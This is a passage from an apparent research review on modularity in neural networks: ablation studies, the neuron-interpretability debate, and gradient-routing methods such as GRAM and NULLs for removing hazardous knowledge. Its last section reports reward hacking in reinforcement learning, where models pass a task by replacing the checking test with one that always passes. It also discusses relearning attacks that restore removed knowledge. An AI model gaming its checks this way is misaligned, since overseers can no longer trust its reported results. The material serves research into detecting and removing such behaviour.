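A neuron with a variance of 9 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.8. They counted a neuron as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which was true of 74% of the softplus neurons but only 30% of the tanh neurons. They then ablated each part on new trials, with these results:

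| Level | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by their scores | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned grouping of the tanh neurons did little better than the ranking, with an index of 0.08. A random response would count as correct about 20% of the time, so a network that starts at just over 95% can't score much above 0.8 on the index unless ablation makes it worse than guessing. The softplus networks come close to complete separation, while the tanh result is well short of it but still shows a clear double dissociation, which ablating neurons did not reveal.

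In the softplus column, the invertible map scores slightly lower than the rotation, although every rotation is also an invertible map. The search evidently doesn't always find the best map, so a low score is weak evidence that no separation exists. Saha and colleagues report each result as one number, without a range across training runs.

A second experiment covers ten training runs. Tanh networks received noisy information about motion and colour at the same time, with a signal to report one or the other. Neither neurons nor rotations separated the two decisions, whatever size the researchers chose for the blocks, but an invertible map did. These are the average accuracies:

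| Ablated part | Motion decisions (%) | Colour decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The average intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the average unintended losses are 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The index cannot exceed about 0.37, because guessing gives 50%. The two subspaces are quite selective but not independent. Both decisions also lose about 15 points without the residual, so they rely on something they share or on spare copies of information.

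This experiment also shows that finding information in a subspace doesn't prove the network needs that subspace to make its decisions. Using an older method, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal. It explained 77% of the variation in signal strength, but deleting it lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%.

### Images and sentences

For the image and language models, Saha and colleagues looked up which images or sentences lay closest together in each subspace. They didn't delete a subspace and test what the model could still do, although the study's abstract describes similar dissociations under ablation in these models.

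The training images combined 800 photographed scenes with 800 artistic styles, and the test images combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles. Each test image therefore had 99 others with the same scene and 99 with the same style. The researchers found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace, counted how many shared its style, and divided this by the corresponding number in the content subspace. They calculated a similar ratio for content. A ratio of 1 means that the two subspaces are equally good at finding matches. These are the ratios for Swin-Base, an image transformer:

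| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Bounded invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other designs showed the same pattern, but the ResNet family did not. In ResNet-50, both ratios stayed below 1.2 even with an invertible map.

The language experiments tested whether grammar and meaning separate. "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same structure as "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting", but a different meaning. One test mixed a single sentence that matched the original's structure with 70 paraphrases of the original, and used the model's activations to pick out the structural match. In GPT-2 XL, the grammar subspace was no more accurate than the meaning subspace when each subspace was a set of coordinates. With an invertible map, the meaning subspace was 95% less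 accurate than the grammar subspace. The reverse test mixed one paraphrase with 70 sentences of matching structure, and there the grammar subspace was 79% less accurate. The grammar result is more impressive because sentences with matching structure share few words, whereas paraphrases often share words with the original, so finding them may require little understanding of meaning.

Of the image subspaces, style better predicts brain activity in early visual areas, and content better predicts activity in areas involved in recognising objects. This supports the labels that Saha and colleagues gave the subspaces.

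These results show that the models hold different kinds of information in different directions, but not that deleting the grammar subspace would make a model lose its grammar and keep its grasp of meaning. The motion direction in the recurrent networks would also have passed a test for information. Saha and colleagues call behavioural tests a natural next step, such as deleting the content subspace and checking whether the model can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects.

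### Could the search create the separation?

A map for 256 neurons has 65,536 entries, so a search has many ways to find a separation that the network doesn't use. Training weight masks carries a similar risk, since the masks can introduce functions that the network never had.

Saha and colleagues tested the learned maps on new trials to rule out maps that fit only the trials used to train them. For each motion-and-colour network, they also tried 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned one. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps. When they shuffled the correct answers before training the maps, the average was 0.010.

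They also tried pairs of tasks that should be hard to separate, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best index for any such pair was 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. If the method could separate any pair of tasks, it should have separated these too. In an image model, random style and content labels gave ratios close to 1. The method also correctly failed to separate the exact identity of a handwritten digit's image from its category, since the image determines the category.

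This is good evidence that flexibility alone doesn't create the separation, but the controls for the image models leave an important gap. Random labels have no pattern that could carry over to new images, so any method would fail on them. Real styles differ in colour and texture, and a map might pick these out from any rich description of an image, even one the model never learned to produce. Saha and colleagues did not report running the same search on an untrained image model, which would show how much of the separation comes from the pictures and the map.

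An untrained recurrent network has no meaningful accuracy for ablation to reduce, so an experimenter would first have to train its output weights until it did reasonably well, leaving its internal connections random. If the search then found subspaces as separate as those in the fully trained network, the separation would be weak evidence that training had organised that network into modules.

### Directions that only appear to carry a function

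Even an intervention that changes behaviour as intended can be misleading. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied subspace patching, which replaces the activity along some directions with activity from another input. They argue that this can change a model's answer by opening a pathway the model normally doesn't use.

A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. The first neuron copies the input x, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, although the output would respond to it strongly. The third also copies x, and the output reads it:

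output = 2h₂ + h₃

Without patching, only the third neuron contributes to the output. For x = 4, the activations are (4, 0, 4) and the output is 4. If we patch in the activity from x = 10 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons' axes, the activations become (7, 3, 4) and the output becomes 10, as though we had found where the network stores x.

The direction also passes the usual ablation tests, although it can't be what carries the function. Deleting the activity along it gives (2, −2, 4) and an output of 0, so it seems necessary. Keeping only that activity gives (2, 2, 0) and an output of 4, so it seems sufficient. But deleting the first two neurons removes the whole plane that contains the direction, and the output stays at 4. Deleting the direction alone ruins the output only because it pushes the silent second neuron to −2, which is a form of spoofing.

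Makelov and colleagues report such cases in a task where GPT-2 must choose the right name, and in factual recall. Hase and colleagues had found that editing a fact can work in layers where tracing doesn't locate it, and Makelov and colleagues use the same idea to explain why. They don't reject subspace methods altogether, and describe a successful case in the name task, where earlier work on the circuit had shown where to look.

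In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their subspaces. The reply is a reason not to dismiss a subspace just because it includes some unused directions. But the arithmetic of the small network still holds, so a successful intervention alone is not enough evidence for a subspace.

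Saha and colleagues' random maps don't rule out this problem, because a misleading direction is not random. A search with the correct labels could find it even if random maps and shuffled labels failed. The failures on overlapping tasks are more reassuring but not conclusive. Deleting larger subspaces that contain the one for motion would be a direct check. If deleting more did less harm to motion decisions, the original subspace would be suspect.

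### Why hidden neurons can look cleaner

Han and colleagues found that different kinds of reasoning in large language models depend on largely separate neurons. This seems to conflict with Saha and colleagues' finding that grammar and meaning don't separate by coordinates. However, the two studies tested different functions and examined different parts of the model. Han and colleagues selected hidden neurons inside the MLP blocks, while Saha and colleagues used coordinates of the residual stream, taken from the output of a late layer and averaged over the words of a sentence.

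*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how MLP neurons relate to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. Suppose a grammar neuron with activation a writes along (1, 1)/√2, and a physics neuron with activation b writes along (1, −1)/√2. Together they add (a + b)/√2 to the first coordinate of the stream and (a − b)/√2 to the second, the same mixture as in the two-neuron example. Deleting either neuron harms one function, while deleting either coordinate harms both.

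Completely separate hidden neurons can produce a thoroughly mixed residual stream. In most models, each MLP block also has several times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so the vectors these neurons write to the stream can't all be at right angles to each other. A claim that a model is or isn't modular at the level of neurons should specify which numbers count as neurons.

### Does each neuron have one job?

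The case for hidden neurons became a public dispute in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

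Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. If networks mixed unrelated concepts when they ran out of room, the smaller versions should instead have had more mixed neurons. This is a good argument against superposition as the explanation for that network, though a language model has far more to represent.

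Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations. Many apparent mixtures seem to come from a neuron's role growing during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

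*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to split activations into simpler features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), another model given written descriptions of neurons could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several functions and no dominant one.

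In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined how neurons affect the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output is the same in both cases, although its inputs make it seem to mix computing with religion.

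Critics mostly object to how much Cammarata infers from such results. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists several of these critics in its summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and thinks the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

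Modularity depends on those combinations. The "John" neuron has one clear job, but it is used for two unrelated facts, so it belongs to neither a computing module nor a religion module. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of them represent something related to the fact. So even if we can interpret every neuron involved, we may not find a separate part that holds the fact. The two-neuron example shows the opposite, since neither neuron has a single job but the functions separate perfectly.

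The number of neurons at work is also large. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in one Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a correct label for every neuron, a researcher would have to find out which of them work together and whether a group can fail without affecting the others.

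If a function occupies a subspace, a developer can in principle delete the function without finding neurons that serve it alone. Saha and colleagues did this in recurrent networks, which have a single hidden state, by deleting the subspace again at every step. A language model has many layers, and later ones could write the deleted information back or recompute it from what remains. Even methods that train a model to lose knowledge often fail to remove it. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who deletes a subspace from a language model would therefore need to test whether the function can still be elicited.

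## Modules built during pretraining by routing gradients

With most of the methods discussed so far, researchers have to find where a function developed during training. Gradient routing lets a developer choose the location beforehand. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how every weight should change to reduce the error on that example. In gradient routing, the example's label determines which weights may change. If text about virology can change only one small group of neurons, whatever the network learns from that text has to be stored there, and the developer can later delete the group. A penalty on connections between clusters can also separate groups of neurons, but gradient routing determines what each group learns as well.

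The claim at issue here is about control, so elicitation tests matter as much as the ablation itself.

### From handwritten digits to Wikipedia

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and redraws the picture from them. Pictures of 0 to 4 could update the network only through the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only through the other 16. They then trained a new network to redraw all ten digits from only the second 16 numbers. It redrew 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, a network trained on only one set of digits also captures the other set well, so the separation did not come from the digits themselves.

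A language model with 0.7 billion parameters was harder to divide. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text, then trained it on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge returned. The loss stayed 0.18 above its original level on biology text and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The removal was selective only after the repair, probably because the model had never had to work without those neurons.

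In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained their models to work without the removable parameters by setting those parameters to zero on text labelled "general". On text labelled "biology", the whole network made the prediction, but only the removable parameters changed. They blocked changes to the other weights directly, whereas Cloud and colleagues had earlier blocked the signals that flow backwards through the network. The earlier method disturbed the training of other weights and still let some information through.

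They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. After the reserved heads and neurons were ablated, the routed model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given loss on other subjects. An ordinary model reached the same general performance as the routed model with about 5% less training compute.

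The removal was also hard to reverse. The ablated model and the more strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to catch up with a model trained on everything, while a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, needed only 50.

### Why a module can learn from unlabelled text

Leaving labelled biology articles out of training doesn't remove all the biology, because labels are never complete. An article on medicine or farming, for example, may contain a good deal of it. Cloud and colleagues compared this kind of filtering with routing. They trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove what the models had learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering out the labelled ones did, but it also did more harm to performance on other stories.

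Their explanation, which they call absorption, is that labelled stories first build features in the module that help to predict forest stories. When the model later trains on an unlabelled forest story, the module is active and already predicts much of the text, so little error remains for the other weights to learn from. This can work only if the module takes part in predicting unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues saw no such effect in DEMix, an older design that runs only one expert in each layer at a time.

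Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They measured how strongly each text would change each group of parameters if nothing were blocked. As absorption predicts, Spanish text mainly changed the removable parameters and English text mainly changed the others. However, the other parameters responded to Spanish almost as strongly as to English.

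The experiment also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens (words and word fragments), had no label, the ablated model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the second number divided by the first, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns freely from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these models are tiny and Spanish is unusually easy to tell from English.

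### Core and auxiliary modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each MLP block consists of a large core and one small auxiliary module for each specialist domain. The output of the block is

h_out = core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(h_in)

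where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The label of the training text determines which parts are active and which may change:

| Training batch | Active parts | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, and with probability p_cr one random module | All active parts |
| Virology text | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core with probability p_as |

Here the core includes everything the domains share, such as the attention heads. If p_as is 0, virology text never changes the core, which gives the strictest isolation. The virology module still benefits from the core's general knowledge, because both are active when the model makes predictions. The other probability, p_cr, is there so that the core learns to work both with and without a module.

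In experiments with real specialist text, Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0.5, so the core also learned from half of the virology batches. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, instead describes the core as frozen whenever the model learns from specialist text.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

Roland and colleagues also trained separate models on filtered data to find out how much of an ability survives ablation. If GRAM works, a model without its virology module should be about as good at virology as a model trained without the virology papers. This test is much more informative than a comparison with random components of the same size.

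They report results as a compute ratio. For a given kind of text, it is

compute ratio = s(model's loss) / s(baseline's final loss)

where the baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data, and s(loss) is the training step at which the baseline reached that loss. Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology was 2.5 at step 6,000 and 2.4 at the end. An ablated model with a loss of 2.5 then scores 6,000/10,000 = 0.6. The researchers fit a smooth curve to about 100 measurements of the baseline's loss and extend it beyond the end of training, so a model that beats the baseline scores above 1.

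A model can still predict much of a virology paper after its virology ability is removed, because most of the paper consists of ordinary English and general science, which the model learns from other text. In a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, removal mainly made words such as "latency" and "viral" harder to predict. The target score after removal is therefore that of the filtered model, not zero.

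The ratio can also make a small difference look large. Loss falls slowly late in training, so in the example above, a score of 0.6 corresponds to a loss only 4% higher than the baseline's.

### Story topics that can be switched off

The first test used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, each got a module in a model with 26 million parameters. Filtering required five models, one without any of the four topics and four with one topic each. Roland and colleagues also tested these alternatives:

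- **Low-rank adapters (LoRA).** They trained a model on the other 44 topics, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each of the four.
- **Full fine-tuning.** They trained a separate copy of that model on each topic.
- **MaxEnt.** They trained a model on everything, then trained it to make its predictions on unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.
- **DEMix.** They gave each domain an expert of the same size, without a shared core MLP.

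The last column of the table gives the score on removed topics after an elicitation test, a brief fine-tuning on 128 passages from each topic. The figures are average compute ratios over three training runs:

| Method | General stories | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed, after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
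| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM is very close to filtering in every column. After elicitation, it rose from 0.77 to 0.86. The filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover, improved by the same amount, so both were learning the topic from the new examples. MaxEnt rose almost to the baseline's level, so it must have left most of the knowledge in place.

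The table also shows why a low score on removed topics proves little by itself. DEMix had the lowest score, but only because it was bad at all the stories. LoRA's lower score may also partly reflect its weaker general performance.

In one sample, a boy hears a strange whirring noise outside his home before dawn. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote a coherent continuation about tiny robots in the fields instead.

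Varying p_as shows how much the result depends on freezing the core. At p_as = 0, removed topics scored 0.69 before elicitation and 0.78 after. At 1, where the core learned from every specialist batch, they scored 0.89 and 0.97, hardly better than MaxEnt. A dedicated module active only for its own topic is therefore not enough for removal in this setting. But strict isolation also lowered the score on the retained topic, which was 0.88 at 0 and 1.04 at 1.

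The other probability works best at moderate values. When the modules were never trained on general stories, switching one on lowered the score on those stories from 0.98 to 0.87. When a module was always on for general stories, the core came to depend on it and scored only 0.79 alone.

### Four specialist domains

In a second test, closer to the intended use, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general data included papers in the same format as the specialist ones. Without them, a module might have scored well by learning how papers are laid out.

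GRAM's scores were again close to those of the filtered models on general text, retained domains and removed domains. With the virology module on, the virology score was about 0.98. As the researchers gradually turned down the module's output, the virology score fell, while the score on general text stayed near 1. Training the five filtered models took five times as much compute as training the single GRAM model.

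The elicitation test consisted of fine-tuning each model on 512 passages from a removed domain, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 epochs. GRAM and LoRA resisted relearning about as well as filtering, while the model treated with MaxEnt recovered most of what it had lost.

The match on retained domains is partly due to tuning. The way the researchers combined batches weakened the modules' training, so they compensated by training GRAM on the specialist text three or four times as often. This can't explain why removal worked, since the extra training should, if anything, leave more specialist knowledge in the core.

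### What the success of adapters implies

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test, although it involves no routing during pretraining. Its base model is pretrained on data filtered to exclude the specialist text, and deleting an adapter restores that model exactly. Most of the benefit in this test therefore seems to come from keeping specialist text away from the shared weights, which a developer can also do by adding the specialist knowledge in adapters after pretraining.

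The form of the module also matters little. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters and the add-ons for fine-tuning as small MLPs. Swapping the form changed the scores only a little, and less than changing the training procedure did.

Adapters may be the simpler choice for a developer who has complete labels and switches on only one specialist domain at a time. Roland and colleagues caution that their setting favours adapters because it uses little specialist data and passes through it once, and that adapters may lack the capacity for more data. They also found that GRAM did better than adapters in two situations.

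GRAM's modules can be switched on in any combination, so one model with four modules offers 2⁴ = 16 configurations, each of which would need a separate model under filtering. With all four modules on, GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, even though the model had never trained with all four active. With four adapters on, LoRA's scores fell in every domain. GRAM's result shows that its modules don't interfere with one another, but not that the model can combine their skills. Testing that would require problems that need two domains at once, such as writing Lisp code for a nuclear physics calculation.

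### Half of the labels missing

The other situation is incomplete labelling, which Roland and colleagues tested by removing the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text and let every part of the model learn from it. After ablation, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed domains, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99.

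The result is good evidence for absorption because this procedure doesn't assign unlabelled virology papers to the virology module. The core could have learned the material instead, as it did in the filtered model. To get good results, the researchers had to make the core slightly smaller and each module much smaller. They don't yet have direct evidence of the mechanism.

They also removed labels at random, but a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, perhaps dangerous material in unusual wording or another language. The labelled examples might not build features that help with that text. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question. Wrong labels may be worse than missing ones. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a related method that gives each repeated passage its own set of neurons. The method isolated the passages less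 well when the identifiers that select those neurons were wrong half the time.

### Models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes. Larger models got more data, and the amount of specialist text was always 1% of the amount of general text. At every size, the results for GRAM and LoRA were close to those for filtering. As the models grew, the score on removed domains fell, while the score on general text stayed near the baseline. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language found in any text, while larger models learn more of what is found only in specialist text.

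Roland and colleagues note in the blog post that larger ablated models are still better in absolute terms at the removed abilities, such as virology. The score is relative to a baseline that also improves with size, so it doesn't measure the absolute level, which matters most to someone worried about misuse.

The elicitation results also improved with model size, but partly because the test always used about half a million tokens. By the researchers' figures for the training data, that is over a fifth of what the smallest model would have seen on one domain and about 0.2% of what the largest would have seen. An attacker trying to restore a larger model's knowledge would probably collect more text. The researchers acknowledge that the budget represents a limited adversary and that even filtered models would partly recover with much more data or compute.

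The evidence is also thinnest for the largest models. Each size below 2 billion parameters had three training runs, but 2 and 5 billion had only one each. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on retained virology was well above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined batches, which made the extra specialist text unnecessary. They believe better settings would bring the score back into line with filtering. A comparison at 200 million parameters supports this explanation, but they did not repeat the largest run.

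### Entangled knowledge and later training

All these results measure how well a model predicts text, averaged over many words. Nobody tested, for example, whether an ablated model could help someone plan a cyberattack. A model might predict most of a virology paper badly and still correctly state the few facts that matter for a weapon, or predict most of the paper well and get those facts wrong.

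Some abilities may also be impossible to separate. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. If a developer leaves general biology in the core, the model might work out some of the missing virology after the virology module is removed, but moving general biology into the module takes it away from ordinary users. Filtering the training data has the same problem, so a routed model that matches a filtered one still has it.

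A user could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. A reader raised a similar objection in the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' post. The reply was that a company could monitor what users supply, and that needing to provide large amounts of virology text is still an obstacle for an attacker. Monitoring would not help once the model's weights are public.

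It is also unclear whether turning such a model into an assistant would reinforce the separation or erode it. This usually takes further training on instructions and on feedback about answers. If the virology module is on during that training, for example, the core might learn some virology from the model's own answers. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

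### A removable part for every Wikipedia article

GRAM handles a few broad domains. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made each of about six million Wikipedia articles removable from a one-billion-parameter model. Their method, NULLs, gives each layer 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article's title determines a random set of 100 sinks, the only sinks active when the model trains on that article. These sets can overlap. To remove an article from the model, the developer stops using its set.

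Unlike GRAM, NULLs lets the shared neurons learn from every text. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a fact found in only one article is still stored in the sinks. The shared neurons receive conflicting updates from millions of other articles, while the sinks receive far fewer, so the sinks learn the fact first and leave little error for the shared neurons to correct.

They also compared the result with a model retrained without the article. For each fact, they calculated how much more likely the model was to give the right answer than plausible wrong ones. Without the article's sinks, the original model lost the facts that the retrained model also lacked, but kept those that appeared in other articles or that the retrained model could infer. Two unlearning methods, applied after training, damaged knowledge shared with related articles about as fast as they removed the target.

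In another model, Ghosal and colleagues assigned one set of sinks to all seven Harry Potter books. With those sinks removed, the model relearned the books from new excerpts about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within ten steps.

This probably works because other articles rarely repeat an isolated fact, so the shared neurons have little chance to learn it. By contrast, thousands of papers reinforce the basics of virology, which is probably why GRAM removed little when its core could learn from every specialist batch. The Harry Potter result suggests that the method can also handle a larger body of related text, but characters and plots may still be easier to isolate than a skill.

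An article shares its sinks with other articles, so they are not a separate part in the usual sense. Each sink neuron is used for about 1 in 80 articles, or some 75,000 in all, and two articles share 1.25 sinks on average. Permanently deleting one article's sinks would therefore slightly damage millions of others. In the tests, Ghosal and colleagues instead left the weights in place and switched to the sinks of the most similar article. This is enough for a company that runs the model itself, but anyone with a copy of the weights could switch the original sinks back on. The method also requires the developer to decide before training what counts as a source, and nobody has tested it on models much larger than one billion parameters.

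### Experts that can be kept or removed

Many current language models already consist of parts that look removable. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. The conference abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes its method, GRAM, as a gradient-routed mixture of experts, although GRAM has no learned router.

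However, ordinary experts are not modules for a single subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons in six mixture-of-experts models by how much they contributed to the output on different kinds of text. The top neurons for two samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, overlapped by 58 to 74%, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains. But each domain's neurons were spread over experts that also served other domains. The experts with an unusually large share of the neurons exclusive to one domain made up 13 to 23% of all experts and held 66 to 83% of those neurons. Deleting these experts would miss the remaining neurons and harm other domains.

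*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changes training so that experts form more useful groups. An ordinary router chooses experts separately for each token, so the experts often specialise in things like punctuation or prepositions. EMO first chooses a pool of experts for the whole document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts for the same subject come to work together without any labels. The pool size varies randomly during training so that the model can later run with groups of different sizes.

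The model has 14 billion parameters and uses one billion for each token. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. With an eighth of the experts, accuracy fell by 3 points, compared with 15 in the ordinary model. This is strong evidence that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, and running only that group could save a lot of memory. It doesn't show that the group is necessary, so a developer couldn't assume that deleting the mathematics experts would remove the model's ability to do mathematics. The other experts might also have that ability.

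*FlexOlmo* (2025) guarantees removal in a simpler way. Data owners train experts separately on their own private data, and a developer then combines them with an expert trained on public data, without joint training. Only an owner's expert learns from that owner's data, so leaving out the expert removes everything the model learned from the data. Adding the private experts improved performance on 31 tasks by an average of 41% over the public expert alone. The guarantee covers only the data, so the model will still have any skill that the public data or another owner's data also teach. Ghosal and colleagues also object that experts trained apart can't learn from one another's data, which would be a serious loss if every article or user needed its own expert.

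## Separating reward hacking from wanted skills in reinforcement learning

GRAM and similar methods separate fields of knowledge, such as virology, which a classifier can usually recognise from the words of a text. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used gradient routing to isolate an unwanted behaviour called reward hacking, which means cheating at a task to score highly without solving it as intended. Models can learn this in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

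The main experiment used an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). In one puzzle, the model has to make 98 from the numbers 44, 19 and 35. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checks the answer, and it returns both. It can solve the puzzle by writing 44 + 19 + 35, or replace the test with one that always passes. Khalifa and colleagues define a proxy reward, which is 1 if the returned test passes, and a true reward, which is 1 if the answer obeys the original rules. Training uses only the proxy reward. An attempt is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

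### How a behaviour differs from a field of knowledge

An honest answer and a hack can both be written for the same puzzle in the same programming language, so subject matter doesn't separate them. The model also learns from its own attempts, so its training data depends on what it has learned so far.

Developers also have different aims for dangerous knowledge and reward hacking. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity lab that needs a model with advanced virology, while everyone else gets the model without it. Nobody needs the part of the network that produces reward hacking, so a developer can delete it permanently.

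Reward hacking is less obviously one function, because it is defined by its outcome and different habits can produce that outcome. Khalifa and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model whose hacks always changed the puzzle's target number. A seven-billion-parameter model that had first been trained on another model's recorded solutions almost always changed the test instead. A part of the network responsible for one of these habits may not be responsible for the other.

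Labels are also likely to be incomplete, and a few missed examples can matter. Only 1.2% of those recorded solutions were hacks, but after reinforcement learning the larger model hacked on 96% of puzzles. With reinforcement learning alone, it had not learned to hack.

### Two adapters on a frozen model

The method of Ward and colleagues is called GRAFT, for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning. They froze a pretrained model and added two small banks of neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, beside the MLP block in every layer. With input x, the three parts together output

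MLP(x) + retain(x) + forget(x)

Both adapters initially output zero. In Qwen3-8B, each adapter had 64 neurons per layer, and the two together added about 0.7% to the model's parameters.

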